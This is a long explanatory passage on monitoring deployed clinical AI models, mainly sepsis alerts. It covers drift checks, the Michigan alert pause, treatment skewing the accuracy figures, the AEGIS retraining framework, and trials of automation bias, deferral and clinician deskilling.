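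Input checks and alert counts are fast because they don't depend on patient outcomes. The data team can check for missing or impossible values every hour, and would probably notice the new lactate units on the first day. In the 10,000-stay example, the model flags about 23 of 192 stays in a typical week, so a doubling would be noticeable within a week.

Alert counts can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. At the three Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, 13.6% of scores from a patient's first two hours crossed the alert threshold, compared with at most 2.9% of later scores. If stays became shorter, a larger share of all scores would raise an alert even if the model scored each patient as before.

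Calibration takes longer to check because the hospital has to wait for outcomes, but it can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the AUROC. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) simulated a condition that gradually became more or less common over 12 months. The AUROC stayed near 0.83, while the average gap between predicted and true risk grew from 2 to 12 percentage points. The simulation doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

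Of the checks in the table, only chart review is a direct search for patients the model missed. In the example, the model misses 160 recorded cases a year, or about 13 a month, few enough for a small group of clinicians to review. They should also read some records with neither an alert nor a diagnosis, to look for unrecognised sepsis. This is slow. If one in 100 of those 8,640 patients had unrecognised sepsis, there would be 86 cases a year, but a random sample of 100 records would contain only one on average.

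When clinicians override a model during routine care, they produce monitoring data without extra work. *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) counts overrides as evidence, along with clinicians' edits, ratings and later actions. But overrides may rise either because the model has become worse or because staff are tired of its alerts. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) reports that an NHS trust studied disagreements between clinicians and a fracture-detection program during its deployment. A second expert can settle a disagreement about a fracture by looking at the same X-ray, but disagreements about sepsis are harder to settle because the patient may have had antibiotics for days by the time anyone reviews the case.

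Incident reports depend on somebody connecting a patient's harm with the model. A nurse can report a harmful response to an alert but is unlikely to report an alert that never came. The US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events has a similar gap, because a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as an adverse event and so cannot be recorded there. The database held 943 reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, according to an analysis by Babic and colleagues cited in *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026).

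### Why one month is too short

A hospital with 10,000 stays a year and a sepsis rate of 4% sees about 33 cases a month. At a sensitivity of 60%, the model flags about 20 of them. The standard error of that percentage is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 33) = 0.085,

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 17 percentage points either way. Any monthly result between 43% and 77% is therefore compatible with a model that hasn't changed. A real fall of ten points, from 60% to 50%, means that the model flags 16 or 17 patients instead of 20, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

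To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the hospital needs about 190 cases, which take nearly six months to accumulate. By then the model will have missed about 19 patients it would previously have flagged. A hospital of the same size with a sepsis rate of 2% would need almost a year. If the fall affected only a subgroup with a tenth of the cases, the first hospital would need nearly five years to detect it.

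If a hospital tests a model every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false signal, the chance of at least one false signal in a year is 46%. A chart that adds up the monthly shortfalls in performance is better than separate monthly tests at finding a small, lasting decline, but it still needs enough cases to detect one.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUROC varied between 0.66 and 0.74 during 19 weeks of use. The variation could be drift or chance, depending on how many cases each period contained.

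### The sepsis alerts that Michigan paused

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from version 1 of Epic's sepsis model because nurses reported getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked these reports against alert counts. They used scores from Michigan and three other health systems, in New York, Boston and St Louis, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day, at a score threshold of 6.

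| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% but daily alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on average, but the cancellations alone can't explain the rise in alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the earlier 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a rate of 14%, and the actual rate was 21%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from a change in who was in the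 hospital or how ill they were.

The nurses were right about the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show whether the alerts were wrong. Many of the additional patients were probably very ill, and the researchers note that more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Accurate alerts can still be a burden when staff are short, and a hospital's response to a sepsis alert may assume a bacterial infection rather than a viral one. The study therefore documents that the alert system failed under new conditions, but it does not prove that the model had become less accurate. Alert counts also cannot confirm or refute Chakraborty's stronger claim that several sepsis models underestimated risk during the pandemic.

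Charting the share of patients with alerts might have given earlier warning. That share stayed at 9% or 10% in the eight weeks before the first case. It was 11% one week after the first case and 15% two weeks after, before or around the time of Michigan's pause. A chart of total alerts would have shown nothing unusual in the first week, because patient numbers fell as the share rose. But these figures combine 24 hospitals, and the trend was less consistent at the smaller ones.

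The study does not report whether patients did better or worse without the alerts. A governance committee in that position has to decide whether to turn off alerts before it can know how well the model is working, because checking its sensitivity would take months. Wong and colleagues argue that hospitals need to be able to assess and disable alerts quickly. Michigan could do so because nurses complained and someone had the authority to act.

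### When successful treatment looks like a false alarm

A model's recorded accuracy can fall because its alerts lead to treatment that prevents sepsis. In the 10,000-stay example, 240 of the 1,200 alerts concern patients who would develop sepsis without prompt treatment. Suppose doctors treat all 240 promptly, and a quarter of these patients recover before they meet the definition of sepsis. The 60 alerts for those who recover then count as false instead of true.

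| | Without early treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 240 | 180 |
| False alerts | 960 | 1,020 |
| Missed cases | 160 | 160 |
| PPV | 20% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 53% |

A governance committee that saw only the last column might switch the model off. If staff had ignored every alert, the recorded PPV would have stayed at 20% and the model would have looked better.

Alerts can also raise the recorded PPV by prompting the cultures and antibiotics that the research definition of sepsis requires. If 60 patients with false alerts were recorded as sepsis cases for this reason, the recorded PPV would be 20% again, but 120 records would be wrong. Treatment may therefore have changed the figures even when the PPV is steady.

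A quarter is probably too high for a model like version 1 at Michigan, where most of the sepsis patients it flagged received antibiotics on time anyway. The distortion should be greatest where a model gives early warnings and staff act on them.

Retraining on such records can make the model underestimate risk. Suppose 100 patients arrive with kidney infections and similar vital signs, and 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The model gives each a risk of 40%, above its alert threshold of 25%, so staff treat them early and only 20 develop sepsis. The data team then retrains the model on these records, and the new version gives similar patients a risk of 20%, which is too low for an alert. If nobody treats the next 100 early, 40 of them will develop sepsis. Recalibration can cause the same error, because it lowers the predicted risks to match the recorded rate.

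The model in this example has learned the risk for patients who receive an alert and early treatment, but a doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know the patient's risk without either.

### Ways to recover the untreated risk

The most direct remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. The model still scores every patient, but nobody sees the alerts for a randomly chosen tenth of them. These patients receive the hospital's usual care, so their outcomes can be used to measure the model's accuracy without the effect of its alerts. The hospital should randomize patients rather than individual alerts, because if the model runs every 15 minutes, staff could otherwise miss one alert for a patient and see the next.

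In the example, this would withhold about 120 alerts a year, 24 of them about patients who would develop sepsis without prompt treatment. If early treatment prevents a quarter of such cases, about six patients a year would develop sepsis that an alert could have prevented. After one year, the PPV among the withheld alerts would be 20%, give or take seven percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from 15% among the alerts that staff saw. The hospital would need more than four years for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Withholding half the alerts would shorten that to about a year and a half, but would raise the number of preventable sepsis cases from about six to about 30 a year.

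Withholding some alerts is hard to object to when nobody has shown that they help, and comparing cases with and without alerts is also a way to find out whether they do. An ethics board would have more reason to refuse once there is good evidence of a benefit.

Another remedy is to use records from periods when the alerts were off. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* proposes a trial in which researchers stop using a sepsis model for any group of patients it seems to harm, return those patients to standard care, and retrain the model on data from the pause before using it for that group again. The alerts would not have affected these records, but the pause would come at an unusual time. Records from Michigan's pause in April 2020, for example, would mostly have described the first wave of COVID-19, which is a poor basis for predicting sepsis in other years.

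Records from silent running before launch are also unaffected by alerts, and collecting them doesn't deprive anyone of an alert already in use. However, they become outdated, which is a problem because models are retrained to correct for drift. A data team can instead try to estimate statistically what would have happened without treatment. That works only if the records include everything that led doctors to treat some patients sooner than others, and they don't capture cues such as a nurse's worried look.

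Clinicians can also read the charts of patients who had an alert, received early treatment and never met the definition of sepsis, and judge which of them had a worsening infection. These judgements would be uncertain, and knowing about the alert might influence them, but even a small sample would help the committee avoid treating every such patient as a false alarm.

### AEGIS: four decisions and a separate alarm

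AEGIS is a framework that Afdideh and colleagues, mostly at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, published in October 2026. It gives developers a fixed procedure for retraining a model and deciding whether to release the result, and is meant to support the change plans that developers agree with regulators. It uses three sets of records. The training set grows with each round. A "golden" set stays the same and is never used for training, so every version is tested on the same records. The newest batch of patient records is first used to test for drift and then, after expert review, added to the training set.

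The framework then makes one of four decisions about the new version. It works down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. These are the main rules from the sepsis test:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 65% |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below the first version's 72.3% |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | The new patients' data differ moderately from the reference data |
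| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use performs badly on the newest patients, or if their data differ greatly from the reference data. The separation matters because a hospital may or may not have a good replacement for a failing model. The most serious result is an alarm together with a rejection, which means that the model in use is at risk and the new one is not safe to release.

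The researchers tested AEGIS on public intensive care records with a simple sepsis model. The first six rounds used patients from one hospital, and AEGIS approved every version. They then designed five more rounds to trigger particular decisions. Patients from a second hospital led to conditional approval, a small loss of sensitivity led to clinical review, and 25,000 deliberately corrupted records led to a rejection and an alarm. These results confirm that the rules work as written, but they do not show whether AEGIS would catch an error that nobody had planned.

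In the corrupted round, sensitivity fell to 43%, so most patients with sepsis scored below the threshold. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.92 in the first round to 0.91.

AEGIS's approval of a version with a sensitivity of 69.7% is harder to defend, because in the previous round it had sent a version with 70.2% to clinical review. The later round included 100 records with extreme values, which set off the alarm about the model already in use. The researchers report that without this alarm, the same checks would have sent the new version to clinical review too. They argue that a risk to the model in use strengthens the case for replacing it. A governance committee might conclude the opposite, that clinicians most need to review a new version before it is used when the data have suddenly changed.

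The researchers also tested the drift measure, which compares each of 34 inputs separately with its past distribution, on real differences between the two hospitals, using unaltered records. With batches of 100 patients from the other hospital, the measure never reached the level for conditional approval. It reached that level in 11% of batches of 200 and in every batch of 500, with no false signals from same-hospital batches. A hospital with 10,000 stays a year would collect 500 patients in about 18 days, but a small intensive care unit might need six months. Even with 1,000 patients from the other hospital, the measure stayed well below the alarm level. The researchers consider this appropriate because they reserve the alarm for extreme changes. The drift measure alone would therefore not set off an alarm if a hospital's patients came to resemble those of another hospital.

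The measure covers only the inputs. If a change in practice altered what the same vital signs indicate, AEGIS could detect it only through a fall in performance, which can't be measured without reliable outcome labels. The sepsis model also used data from each patient's whole stay, so it wasn't predicting sepsis in advance. The researchers describe all the thresholds as illustrative and did not measure how much staff time the framework would take.

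In a second test, on brain scans, AEGIS rejected the last five versions of a program that outlines tumours. All five had trained on more scans than the best earlier version but did worse on the golden set. Four were also tested on the newest scans, and they did better there than the earlier version had on its own newest batch. A fixed test set prevents a model from gradually getting worse on familiar patients, but it may also block a version that suits current patients. AEGIS would have approved the rejected versions if its rules had allowed a fall of about two points.

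Treatment can still cause labelling errors in AEGIS. If a hospital acted on the model's alerts, patients saved by early treatment could enter the training set labelled as not having sepsis, unless the expert reviewers recognised them.

### Clinicians' part after launch

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil concludes that oversight disappears when the software goes live, but the review doesn't support that, because a paper about a launch may leave out what the hospital did later. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so readers can't check what counted as a formal mechanism. The conclusion doesn't hold for every hospital, since Sepsis Watch at Duke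 had a committee with doctors and nurses that met after launch.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) makes the broad claim that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. In the 2024 national survey, 58% of US hospitals with predictive models said they monitored most or all of them. Both statements could be true if much of that monitoring is superficial.

Thorough monitoring is difficult when a hospital uses many AI tools. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* (2026) reports that Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and adds at least 12 a month. It used to track them in spreadsheets, and each vendor's performance report covered only its own product. Mount Sinai in New York, which has more than 100 uses of AI, has an independent team that tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards. The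 hospital is testing whether a commercial platform can reduce that work, but its chief digital transformation officer says the platform cannot yet automate the whole process.

Relying on bedside staff to notice errors is no substitute for monitoring studies. Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine, told a conference that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (2026). He added that there are not enough people to do it. Michigan's nurses did notice a flood of alerts on their own wards. But a ten-point fall in sensitivity would have meant three or four missed patients a month across a whole hospital, and no single nurse would have seen the pattern.

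Clinicians can contribute more if the hospital gives them a specific task, such as reading the month's missed cases, and the data team supplies the list of cases. They also need to know which version of the model produced each score. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends that hospitals keep their own record of the version in use, separate from the vendor's. Without this record, a data team that finds a fall in accuracy may spend weeks looking for a change in the patients when the cause was a software update.

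## Experiments on clinicians who review a model's output

Whether human review helps depends on how many true alerts clinicians dismiss along with the false ones. In the 10,000-stay example, they could still reject 80% of the false alerts but confirm only 85% of the true ones, instead of 90%.

| | Every alert acted on | Only confirmed alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 240 | 204 |
| False alerts | 960 | 192 |
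| Sepsis cases not caught through alerts | 160 | 196 |
| PPV | 20% | 52% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 51% |

Review still spares 768 patients unnecessary treatment but now delays treatment for 36 who need it, or about 21 spared for each one delayed. If clinicians think a delay does less than about 21 times the harm of an unnecessary treatment, review is worth having, ignoring the staff time it takes. If they think it does 30 times the harm, the hospital would do better to act on every alert.

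The PPV rises only because clinicians confirm true alerts more often than false ones. Before review, the odds that an alert is true are 240 to 960, or 1 to 4. Clinicians confirm 85% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, so the odds for a confirmed alert are 0.85 ÷ 0.20, or 4.25, times higher. That makes them 4.25 to 4, a PPV of about 52%. A reviewer who confirmed 85% of all alerts, true or false, would leave the PPV at 20% and still delay treatment for 36 patients.

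Review can also affect the 160 patients with sepsis whom the model did not flag. If doctors recognise half of them in time without a prompt, 284 patients are treated early, including the 204 with confirmed alerts. If the absence of an alert reassures staff and they recognise only a quarter, the total drops to 244, a loss of 40 patients, compared with the 36 whom reviewers wrongly dismissed.

These percentages are also invented, but researchers have measured some of the behaviour behind them in experiments. They mostly give clinicians written cases (vignettes) with advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong.

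### Following wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two cases unaided, with 73% accuracy, and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased.

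| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

A biased prediction did about four times as much harm as a normal one did good. If the effects were the same elsewhere, a model without explanations would do more harm than good once more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased (2.9 ÷ 14.2).

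Experience gives some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

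Training in using AI doesn't prevent the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. The scores average all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three altered ones, it was about 28 points in those cases. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

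Some experiments on pathology tasks report much lower rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessed whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. In a randomised trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful error from the model in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%).

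That 0.2% is low largely because the lung model was rarely wrong. It displayed an incorrect prediction in 120 observations, so about one in ten of its errors did harm. The mammogram readers saw wrong suggestions 30% of the time, and the Pakistani physicians half the time. A hospital has to know how often its own model is wrong before it can use these figures to estimate harm to its patients.

### Explanations, citations and warnings

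An explanation might help a clinician spot a bad prediction by showing what the prediction is based on. In the 2023 trial, the explanations marked the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. For some biased predictions, they pointed to features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. When the model was biased, clinicians' accuracy was only 2.3 percentage points higher with explanations than without. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

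*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar result from 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction brought accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

Clinicians may be more likely to accept a wrong answer when its citations seem to support it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of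 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the cause could run the other way, since physicians who already found the wrong answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it in the source.

A warning about a particular answer may be more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians trained in AI, who diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the program's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

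The trial doesn't show whether the traffic light or the general accuracy figure made the difference. The trial also used planted errors, which three other models may detect more easily than errors that language models tend to share. A sepsis score could come with a simpler warning that doesn't depend on a second model, such as a note that the last breathing rate measurement is two days old.

### When a clinician and a model together beat both

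Readers can work out from the counts in the CORA study what a physician and a model need to do better together than either does alone. The physicians' 736 decisions fall into four groups.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

The physicians alone were right 521 times, or 71%, and CORA alone 644 times, or 87.5%. Both were wrong in only 44 decisions, so a reviewer who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 94% of the time. With CORA's help, the physicians were right 83% of the time, more often than they were alone but less often than CORA alone.

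The clinicians accepted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where only CORA was right, and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 where only they were right. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have made 31 more errors but avoided at least 61.

Suppose that only the clinician is right in C cases and only the model in M cases. The clinician keeps a share k of the C correct answers and accepts a share a of the model's M correct ones. If nothing changes where the two agree, the pair beats the clinician alone when

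a × M > (1 − k) × C,

and beats the model alone when

k × C > (1 − a) × M.

A much better model makes M large and C small, so the pair can more easily beat the clinician alone but less easily beat the model alone. A reviewer who can tell which cases to distrust raises both k and a, which makes it easier for the pair to beat either one. A reviewer who simply becomes more sceptical raises k but lowers a.

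The number of cases that only the clinician gets right depends on what information the clinician has that the model lacks. A doctor who relies on the same recorded pulse as a sepsis model will probably be misled by a fast pulse in the same cases. A nurse who goes to the bedside and finds the patient in pain can reject the alert for a reason that isn't in the record.

Results from other fields follow the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of individual scores. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than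 whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people working with an AI outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. On average, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

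Many of the participants were students or online workers rather than clinicians. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task in advance between the person and the AI. Their average result was positive, but it could easily be due to chance.

Later reviews of clinical studies reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the pair rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. The benefit was greater when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output at the same time. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that clinicians with a language model did not always outperform the model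 alone, and describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

Medical imaging studies have compared readers with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports a pooled sensitivity of 83% for unaided readers, 88% for readers with AI and 89% for AI alone, with similar specificity. Only three studies tested readers with AI, and the groups came from partly different studies, so the one-point gap between aided readers and AI alone means little. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* reports a pooled sensitivity of 66% without AI and 79% with it, although the difference in overall accuracy was not significant.

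Many studies cannot show whether a clinician using a model does better than the model alone, because they never test the model alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that of 67 diagnostic studies comparing clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported the AI's own performance.

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by trusting a good model too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), tested planned workflows in which the AI gave either a first or a second opinion. Both workflows led to better results than conventional resources,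 but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

### Leaving some cases to the clinician

If clinicians struggle to tell which predictions to distrust, a program could make some of those judgments for them. A deferral system shows the model's prediction when it is likely to help and otherwise leaves the decision to the clinician.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use a diagnostic model's output or defer to a clinician. CoDoC uses past cases for which the model's score, the clinician's decision and the correct diagnosis are all known to learn the range of scores in which clinicians have been more reliable than the model. It defers to clinicians when a new score falls in that range. On past records from UK breast screening,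 CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual reading by two people, without missing more cancers. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models.

Those results were calculated from clinicians' old decisions and the model's scores, on the assumption that a doctor who receives a deferred case will decide as she would have without AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians again treated written cases of respiratory failure, first without AI. The researchers then randomised them to see either all the model's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. The table covers the predictions that the researchers had marked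 for withholding, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its usual level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians seem to have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had confirmed in writing that it didn't mean this. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 points, compared with two points among the 78 who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with such tools may not explain the difference.

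A real system would probably do worse, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. They hid every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones, whereas a real system would show some wrong ones.

When a sepsis model raises no alert, staff also see no output, not even a message that the model has no assessment of the patient. The experiment did not test alerts, but it makes it more plausible that staff will watch unflagged patients less closely. It also suggests a simple precaution, teaching staff what share of sepsis cases the model misses.

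Training a deferral system for sepsis would be difficult. For many patients, the data team would need a reliable diagnosis and a clinician's judgement recorded before the clinician saw the score, and electronic records usually contain neither.

### Loss of unaided skill

Clinicians who rely on a model may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system's introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can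 become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

A six-point fall would matter to patients, but the study can't show that AI caused it. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and patients weren't randomly assigned to have a procedure without AI, so those in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier in the second period, doing 1,382 procedures, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, and doctors may find fewer adenomas when they are hurried.

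Another reason for doubt is that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures done with AI, compared with 28.4% of procedures before AI arrived. If the system helps at all, something other than lost skill, such as a change in patients or workload, may have lowered detection rates after its introduction, both with and without AI. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, although they could start searching less carefully within weeks if they expected the system to find adenomas for them.

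The finding does not apply directly to sepsis, because ward staff still examine every patient, including many whom the model never flags, and so keep practising. They could still lose the habit of suspecting sepsis early in a patient without an alert. A hospital that withholds a random tenth of its alerts could check for this by measuring each year how soon staff treat the patients whose alerts it withheld. If that time grows while the patients stay similar, staff have probably come to depend on the alerts.

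### The case for letting the model act alone

If a clinician working with a strong model does worse than the model alone, the clinician's review may be adding errors. Epocrates reported in August 2026 that Emanuel and colleagues argue in *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care in five basic cognitive tasks of medicine than physicians alone or AI under physicians' control. They call the prospect unsettling but probable. This is a forecast, but the experiments with language models give it some support, because physicians in several of them made the model's answers worse.

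A sepsis model, by contrast, ranks patients by risk, and a clinician makes the diagnosis. Acting automatically on every alert in the 10,000-stay example would mean giving antibiotics to four patients without sepsis for each one with it. A clinician who examines the patient and orders tests should be much better than that at deciding who has sepsis. In the pooled experiments, combinations of a person and a model did best when the person was better at the task than the model. Clinician review may therefore work well for sepsis alerts, but this is an inference from other tasks, because none of these experiments tested them.

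Review also takes time. In another trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. Wang and colleagues found no overall difference in time, but they had only three studies, and the result was compatible with anything from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost per case. On a ward, the wait for someone to become free probably matters more than the minutes spent thinking. An hour's wait would use up more than half of the median warning time from Epic's version 2 at Emory (1.9 hours) and about a tenth of the warning time in Oregon (10.3 hours).

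A hospital can shorten the delay by letting an alert trigger steps that do little harm if the alert is false, such as taking a new set of vital signs, and requiring review only before giving antibiotics or large volumes of fluid. The reviewer would then also have newer information than the model had when it raised the alert.

Some newer AI systems recommend tests and treatments over several days, so a reviewer's correction affects later recommendations. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital cases to such systems and stepped in at the first error. Telling the system only to reconsider resolved 25% of 150 errors, while stating the problem, the right action and the reason resolved 74%. But a new, potentially unsafe decision soon followed 30% of the full corrections, compared with 20% of the instructions to reconsider. The feedback followed a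 fixed format and no patient received the treatment, so the experiment tested how the systems respond to oversight, not how well clinicians provide it. A doctor who corrects such a system would still need to check its next few recommendations.

### What written cases leave out

A vignette contains the facts its author thought relevant, separated from the rest of the record. To measure how much a short extract can reveal, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, showed the language model GPT-5 only the opening of difficult published cases, about 40 words out of roughly 1,080. Its list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of the cases. Its first choice was right in only 12%, so part of the success came from generous scoring, which was done by another AI program. Even so, the opening lines of a published case are more informative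 than the first line of a ward record, which may say only that the patient feels unwell. Vignettes may therefore make AI look stronger than it would be on a ward.

The vignettes also leave out most of what a clinician could add. Participants could not look at the patient, ask a relative what had changed overnight or repeat a blood test an hour later. A reviewer on a ward would catch false alerts mainly in these ways, so vignettes probably understate the value of bedside review.

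Apart from the cases chosen for their errors, the advice in these experiments was also right at least half the time, while four in five sepsis alerts may be false. Each participant saw between six and 50 cases in a quiet room, so the experiments can't measure how often a doctor tired of false alerts dismisses a true one. They don't reproduce the pressure of other patients waiting or the consequences of a mistake, either.

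Evidence from clinical practice is mixed. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which a classification program could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot's assessments, but the notes could also be similar because the chatbot agreed with the physicians. Chen and colleagues cite another deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations reached the final clinical record.

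## Observational studies of alert systems in use

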